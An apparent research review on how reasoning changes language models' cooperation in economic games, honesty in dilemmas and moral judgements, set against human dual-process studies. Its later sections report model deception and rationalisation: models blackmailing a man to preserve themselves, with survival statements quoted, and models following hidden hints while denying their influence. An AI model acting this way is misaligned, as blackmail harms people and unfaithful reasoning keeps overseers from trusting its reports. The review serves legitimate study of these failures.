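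de Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating always pays the player more, whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always did. Like the public goods game in which Recalde and colleagues made some contributions profitable, this version exposes mistakes that an ordinary dilemma hides. If an older model often misses an option that is best for everyone, its generosity in other games may partly reflect a poor grasp of the payoffs.

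The researchers caution that the two generations differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in reasoning. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the game without a conflict when the researchers reduced their thinking, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The procedure also differed, since the newer models explained every decision and the older ones explained none in the main runs.

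### Honesty in everyday dilemmas

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested honesty with short moral dilemmas instead of games. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user can correct the manager or accept the praise. Correcting the manager costs the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. The model has to say which option is better.

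The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families on their own set of dilemmas and an adapted version of an existing set. In one condition, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to answers A and B immediately after the dilemma. In the others, the model first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

When the models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a larger sacrifice. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend the honest option, and longer reasoning generally raised honesty further. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with the human experiments in which time pressure increased honesty, though those results depended heavily on the task. They also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model with adjustable thinking. Reasoning made it more honest too, but its honesty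 hardly differed between the low, medium and high settings.

Because the same models answered with and without reasoning, differences in training can't explain the result. But some of the change may have come from the request to reason. In many of the cases where reasoning changed the answer, the model had already switched to the honest option after receiving the instruction, before it wrote any reasoning. Without reasoning, the models also tended to favour whichever option came last. Reasoning reduced this bias, and honesty rose most when the deceptive option was last. But honesty also rose in nearly every comparison where the honest option was last, so correcting the bias accounts for only part of the improvement.

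The study measured the advice that models give, and a model that recommends honesty to a user may still deceive someone when it acts for itself. The honest answer is also not always the kinder one. In one dilemma, a babysitter has let a vegetarian couple's child eat a chicken sandwich and must tell the parents who ate it. Gemma recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child from punishment. Yuan and colleagues correctly count this as deception, but some people would think it the right thing to do.

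### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues doubt that thinking of good arguments for honesty fully explains why models become more honest when they reason. They gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning traces by the largest Gemma model, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict the outcome. Half of the traces led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. Gemini predicted 97% of the honest recommendations correctly, but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

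The traces reveal more than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Given 100 deceptive and 100 honest traces, the judge would have correctly flagged 53 of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged only 3 of the honest ones. A coin flip would wrongly flag about 50 honest ones. In a repeat with three models, judges identified between 70% and 81% of the deceptive cases, although some of those excerpts revealed the decision.

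The researchers propose that deception is an unstable state. On this account, honest answers occupy a large region of the model's internal space of possible states and deceptive answers occupy small pockets. Writing out reasoning moves the model around this space, so it is more likely to leave a pocket of deception than the larger region of honesty. They tested the idea in several ways:

- They reworded the dilemmas, and deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones.
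- They had the models reason afresh about the same dilemma, with the same result.
- They added small random disturbances to the model's internal activity as it reasoned, and again deceptive answers changed more. The disturbances had little effect when the model answered without reasoning.
- They forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and found that runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones.
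- They blended the internal states behind pairs of matching answers. For the mid-sized Gemma model, the blend kept favouring the original answer for all 192 honest pairs but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. For two smaller models, a difference appeared only after the researchers added random disturbances.

The first three tests are weaker than they look because honest answers were much more common at the start. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering honestly each time it sees any dilemma. On average, 80 of its first 100 answers are honest and 20 are deceptive. If it answers again, 16 of the 80 honest answers become deceptive and 16 of the 20 deceptive ones become honest. Deceptive answers are four times as likely to change, but the model is still honest 80% of the time. A higher rate of change among deceptive answers therefore can't by itself explain why reasoning increases honesty.

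The last two tests avoid some of this problem because one used equal numbers of changes in each direction and the other used matched pairs. They support a real difference in stability, at least in some models. The account also fits the finding that different models changed their answers on different dilemmas. Of the dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one of two models to an honest answer, it switched both in only about 17% on average. If reasoning worked by finding a persuasive argument in the dilemma itself, the overlap should be larger.

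### Why might reasoning lower cooperation but raise honesty?

A public goods game consists almost entirely of payoffs, so a model has little to reason about except who earns what, and keeping the points always earns it more. A dilemma about stolen credit at work involves trust, reputation and a colleague's interests. Reasoning may push a model towards whatever seems to be the goal of the task, which would be a high score in the game and good advice in the dilemma. The newer models' perfect record in the game where cooperating earns more fits this idea.

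Wording can change behaviour without any change in reasoning. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 and 100 of 100 trials. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 12.8% of the time in the first round, before any opponent had moved. Li and Shirado's prompts described giving points to a partner or contributing to a group project, while Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, shuffled their order and announced the number of rounds. The games and payoffs also differed, so it is unclear which change mattered. But the gap of more than 80 percentage points is larger than the drop in GPT-4o's cooperation with 15 reasoning steps.

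Some results don't depend on the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote their game as a story, and Llama still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents lost nothing by helping each other and the instructions mentioned no market. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini still began to write about trades and swaps. These models seem inclined to bargain without being prompted to, although the experiment doesn't show whether that comes from reasoning or from the rest of their training.

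Li and Shirado suggest that both halves of their result come from training. Human feedback teaches a model to give cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques descend partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is speculative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasons step by step but kept cooperating, so that technique alone can't be enough to make a model selfish. Human feedback might also explain the result on honesty, if it makes honesty the answer a model tends to return to. Yuan and colleagues studied only models already trained with human feedback, so they couldn't test this.

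To change how Mistral 7B reasons, Liu and colleagues trained it on examples from a public goods game in which a model reasoned about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. It is therefore unclear whether Mistral learned to think further ahead or just to cooperate.

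## Does the human evidence help explain reasoning language models?

Reasoning helps both people and reasoning models adjust their choices to the payoffs, and it can also help both justify something they already favour.

The human evidence on payoffs is fairly good. When Kessler and colleagues let people reconsider for a minute, they gave less where a gift did little good and more where it did a lot. The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested always cooperated when cooperation had the highest payoff, and GPT-4o became less generous when it reasoned about a game in which keeping the points had the highest payoff. On this reading, the effect of reasoning depends on the payoffs and on what the person or model is trying to achieve, and reasoning doesn't make people or models kinder or greedier in general.

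The closest parallel for justification comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning, the term Kunda used for people.

Li and Shirado take the comparison further by likening the human feedback that leads a model to give cooperative first answers to socialisation in childhood. They also warn that models need not follow human patterns and could just as well be greedy at first and generous after considering the outcomes. De Melo and colleagues use the terms of dual-process theory "only as a metaphor".

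### How people and models differ

Under the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn generous habits by dealing with others who can return a favour or retaliate. A model's immediate answer comes instead from training on text and from feedback on its replies. During training, the model loses nothing by recommending sharing, and nobody cheats it if it shares too readily. Its immediate answer therefore mainly reflects what its developers rewarded, and can change with the next version.

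Seconds of thought and amounts of text are also different quantities. Li and Shirado report that o1 took about 26 seconds to respond and GPT-4o about 2, but a model's response time depends partly on the hardware, so these times aren't directly comparable to those of people giving slow and fast answers. The length of a model's reasoning, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), is a better measure but still a poor one, because extra text can help a model even when it contains no argument. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which models did better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler tokens.

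Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, shows how much the amount of reasoning can vary. He gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or set to minimal, then with light reasoning. He asked for a verdict and the ethical theory that best described it.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Ethical labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
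| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Qwen wrote 80 times as much reasoning as Claude, though both were on settings that count as light. Gemini wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer verdicts, so more reasoning did not reliably mean more changes. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios when Madur asked the same question three times in the same setting.

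Participants in the human experiments take home the money they keep, but a model can't spend the points it keeps. Keeping them therefore isn't greed in the ordinary sense, and giving them away isn't a sacrifice. The choice shows how the model responds to a description of a game. The excuse account is also hard to apply to models, because no one has established that they have a moral self-image to protect. Training may create a substitute for one, since *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models increasingly wrote justifications for behaviour that was rewarded but contradicted the principles they were supposed to follow.

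Models' training data also includes writing about the games they play. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that self-interested models often cited the Nash equilibrium to justify their decisions. This is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and in a one-shot public goods game it means everyone keeps their money. A model that recognises the game may be repeating a textbook answer, whereas most people in a laboratory have to work it out. This is partly why Li and Shirado did not tell the models how long their repeated game would last. Madur similarly warns that models may agree on famous dilemmas, such as the runaway trolley, because they have memorised the usual answer.

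The versions of ChatGPT that De Neys and Raoelison tested favored deliberate thinkers, as people do. A model told to think carefully may therefore be imitating how people in its training data write when they want to seem thoughtful.

Finally, training can determine the goal of a model's reasoning. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. It compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to reason step by step before choosing. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their counterparts. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the biggest gap was between Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.58, and a reasoning model built on Llama, which scored 0.87.

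Both models in each pair reasoned first, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the difference between them. A model that has learned to solve problems with correct answers may treat the dilemma as an arithmetic problem and look for the option that leaves the most survivors. This explanation is a guess, because the paired models also differ in other ways. But it would fit Philippsen and colleagues' finding that people behave differently after considering profit than after considering fairness.

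### Does the written reasoning cause the choice?

If reasoning gives a model an excuse, the written reasons must help cause the choice. Samway and colleagues tested part of this by having models reason before choosing in one condition and explain after choosing in the other, where the explanation can't have caused the choice.

They sorted the reasons into those about consequences, such as the number of lives saved, and those about moral principles, such as treating everyone equally. The percentages below are based on the average gap between the two kinds.

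| Order | Reasons about consequences | Reasons about principles | Score for saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned, then chose | 53% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Chose, then explained | 62% | 38% | 0.64 |

The paper describes reasoning before a choice as favouring principles, but on average appeals to principles and to consequences were almost equally common. Reasoning after a choice shifted more clearly towards consequences. This is odd, because models that chose first saved fewer people, yet their explanations focused more on outcomes. This can happen because Samway and colleagues count a person's future contribution to society as a consequence. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can justify the choice by citing the patients the doctor will treat.

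That looks like rationalisation, and Samway and colleagues suspect that models which choose first rely on learned associations with different kinds of people. But the order also changed the choices, so some of the difference in reasons may arise because the models had different choices to explain.

Reasons given beforehand were also more closely related to how often a model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues say they "cannot establish causality" from this, since a model already inclined to save more people may also write more about numbers. *OMIT the Action* (2026) offers a similar account of models that prefer to do nothing in difficult dilemmas. If a model first commits to inaction, its later reasoning may defend that answer, whereas stating a moral principle first can lead it to a different one. The paper posed each dilemma in two framings, so that a consistent model would say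 yes to one and no to the other. Models tended to say no to both, and prompts that called for reasoning first did not always make them consistent, because some answers changed to yes to both.

A model may have already made its choice before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. They could sometimes predict the decision from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could likewise predict, before the reasoning began, when a model would rationalise a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another model that read the entire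 reasoning trace.

These results resemble Haidt's view that reasons mostly come after the judgement, but the decisions were not moral ones. An early leaning can also affect the choice through the reasoning, so a choice that can be predicted in advance may still depend on the reasoning.

How far a model's text lags behind its internal answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 had often settled on an answer to easier exam questions well before its text revealed one. On difficult science questions, the text and the internal activity moved towards the answer together. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that models typically settle on an answer suddenly, often in a single step, and then keep writing without changing it. It isn't obvious whether a moral choice counts as easy or difficult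 in this sense. The payoffs in a one-shot public goods game are simple for a current model to work out, but a dilemma about betraying a friend has no answer to calculate.

The most direct way to find out how a model's written reasoning affects its behavior is to change the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four reasoning models in a scenario where the model could blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each model, they took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often bring back a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept intervening until it stayed out.

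Some sentences expressed a wish for self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations than causes.

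This is the closest existing test of whether a model's stated motives drive a morally loaded choice, and its result is a reason not to assume that they do. It doesn't show that the model had no tendency towards self-preservation, because such a tendency could affect the choice without appearing in the text. The influence of the plans is also less informative than it sounds, because a model that has written a plan to send Kyle a threat has nearly decided to send it.

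Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences usually had little effect on the outcome, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A researcher who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning had no effect. Text from outside the model can affect other tasks, though. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting hints into the reasoning of three open models changed their answers.

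Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a hidden influence can act through the text of a model's reasoning. They chose 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, pulled a model towards a wrong answer. For each question, they took a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint and pasted its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. Usually, no single sentence was responsible. Models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present, and that word is a common sign that they are reconsidering.

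Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. It fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning well, because the bias affects which points the model raises and when it stops checking. It also reconciles the early predictions with the effects of editing, because something in the prompt can favour an answer from the start and the written reasoning can then lead the model towards it.

To support the excuse account, researchers would have to show that a model acts unethically when a moral justification is available and refrains when none is. The blackmail experiment did not test this. Giving a model a hint about an exam answer doesn't test it either, because the hint is not a temptation.

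A model's moral vocabulary can't fill the gap in the evidence. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified more than 600 answers by 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. The models' justifications broadly matched their choices, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages.

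They call this moral ventriloquism and suggest that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning when developers train them to give acceptable answers. The high scores suggest that the models have learned a style. The mismatch between the models' reasoning and their choices is weaker evidence, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices.

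### How much could the human results predict?

Research on models sometimes overstates how clear the human evidence is. Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, "who tend to become less honest given time to deliberate". They cite two papers by Capraro and his collaborators, both of which used the game about group numbers, but the large replications of the die-roll task found no such effect. Li and Shirado mention that the 2012 result on cooperation is still debated, but they present their models as paralleling it.

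The effects also differ greatly in size. Fifteen reasoning steps lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by 63 percentage points, more than 40 times the largest likely effect of time pressure on people. Such a small effect in people is no reason to expect such a large one in a model. The small differences in Affonso's two models are closer to the human average, but that isn't evidence of a shared cause, because effects with different causes can both be close to zero.

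The human evidence on honesty is too mixed to predict whether reasoning will make a model more or less honest. Either result would match some human study, since students told fewer lies after contemplating, but players in Capraro's game were less honest when they deliberated.

The same is true of the dilemmas about self-driving cars. Models that reasoned first chose to save more people, which resembles Capraro and Corgnet's finding that people who had to wait preferred a larger total to equal shares. But promoting intuition has no reliable effect when people choose whether to save several others and harm one as a side effect, and that choice is closer to the one in the car dilemmas. Someone who picks the human comparison after seeing the model's result can therefore find either a parallel or a contrast.

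Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this and still have a good reply. The analogy requires only that people and language models both have a default built from many earlier cases and a slower process that works out what suits the present one, even if their mechanisms and motives differ. The origin of the default isn't essential, since Mosleh and Rand's model of human cooperation can represent either genetic inheritance or imitation. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they could pick up human patterns without human feelings. The analogy has also led to at least one successful prediction. It gave Li and Shirado a reason to test whether reasoning would make generous language models selfish, and in several cases it did.

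This reply makes the analogy a reasonable source of hypotheses, but the human results then explain much less. To predict what reasoning will do to a particular model, we need to know its default and the goal its reasoning serves. We can learn both only by testing the model, not from experiments on students.

### Methods worth borrowing

People who study models can learn more from the mistakes and corrections in the human research than from its average effects. Researchers who let participants choose their own speed mistook differences between fast and slow people for effects of thinking fast or slowly. Comparing an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model creates a similar problem, so de Melo and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount of reasoning within one fixed model.

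Even that comparison can mislead. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a small Qwen model followed group conversations and decided when to speak. With reasoning off, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, it spoke at 23% of them, but it missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%. Switching reasoning off had put the model into a mode in which it almost always spoke, so the difference doesn't show what any particular argument contributed. Mendi and Bent therefore also compare full reasoning with shortened reasoning and with neutral filler. Researchers should also report how many tokens each model wrote, just as experimenters need to check whether people who had to wait thought more than usual.

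The game in which cooperating always pays best shows that tests of understanding can be used with models almost unchanged. Wording, however, needs even more care with models than with people. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to three sets of questions, including one about which group of people to save. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the same prompt shifted them by only 1 to 3. In an extreme case, on a test of stereotypes about age, DeepSeek chose one group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about which group a thoughtful assistant would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

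Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of the user's stated preference, but greatly strengthened the effect of worked examples. A study with a single prompt could therefore find that reasoning helps or harms depending on which cues the prompt contains. Researchers can guard against this by swapping the order of the options, adding cues that favor each option in turn, and changing details that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, changes details such as the weather in a dilemma.

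Asking the model what influenced it is no substitute. Some of Blandfort and colleagues' cues pushed choices in the opposite direction than intended, and in 78% of those trials the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Some of these denials may be true. If a cue raises the share choosing an option from 50% to 65%, most of the models' choices of that option would have been the same without it. But a model has no obvious way to tell which choices those are. People's reports of how much they had reflected were also unreliable in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment.

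Researchers also need to separate advice from action. Madur asked models only what is permissible, and Yuan and colleagues compare a model's advice with a person's own conduct in Capraro's game. A fairer comparison would use what hurried and unhurried people say somebody else should do.
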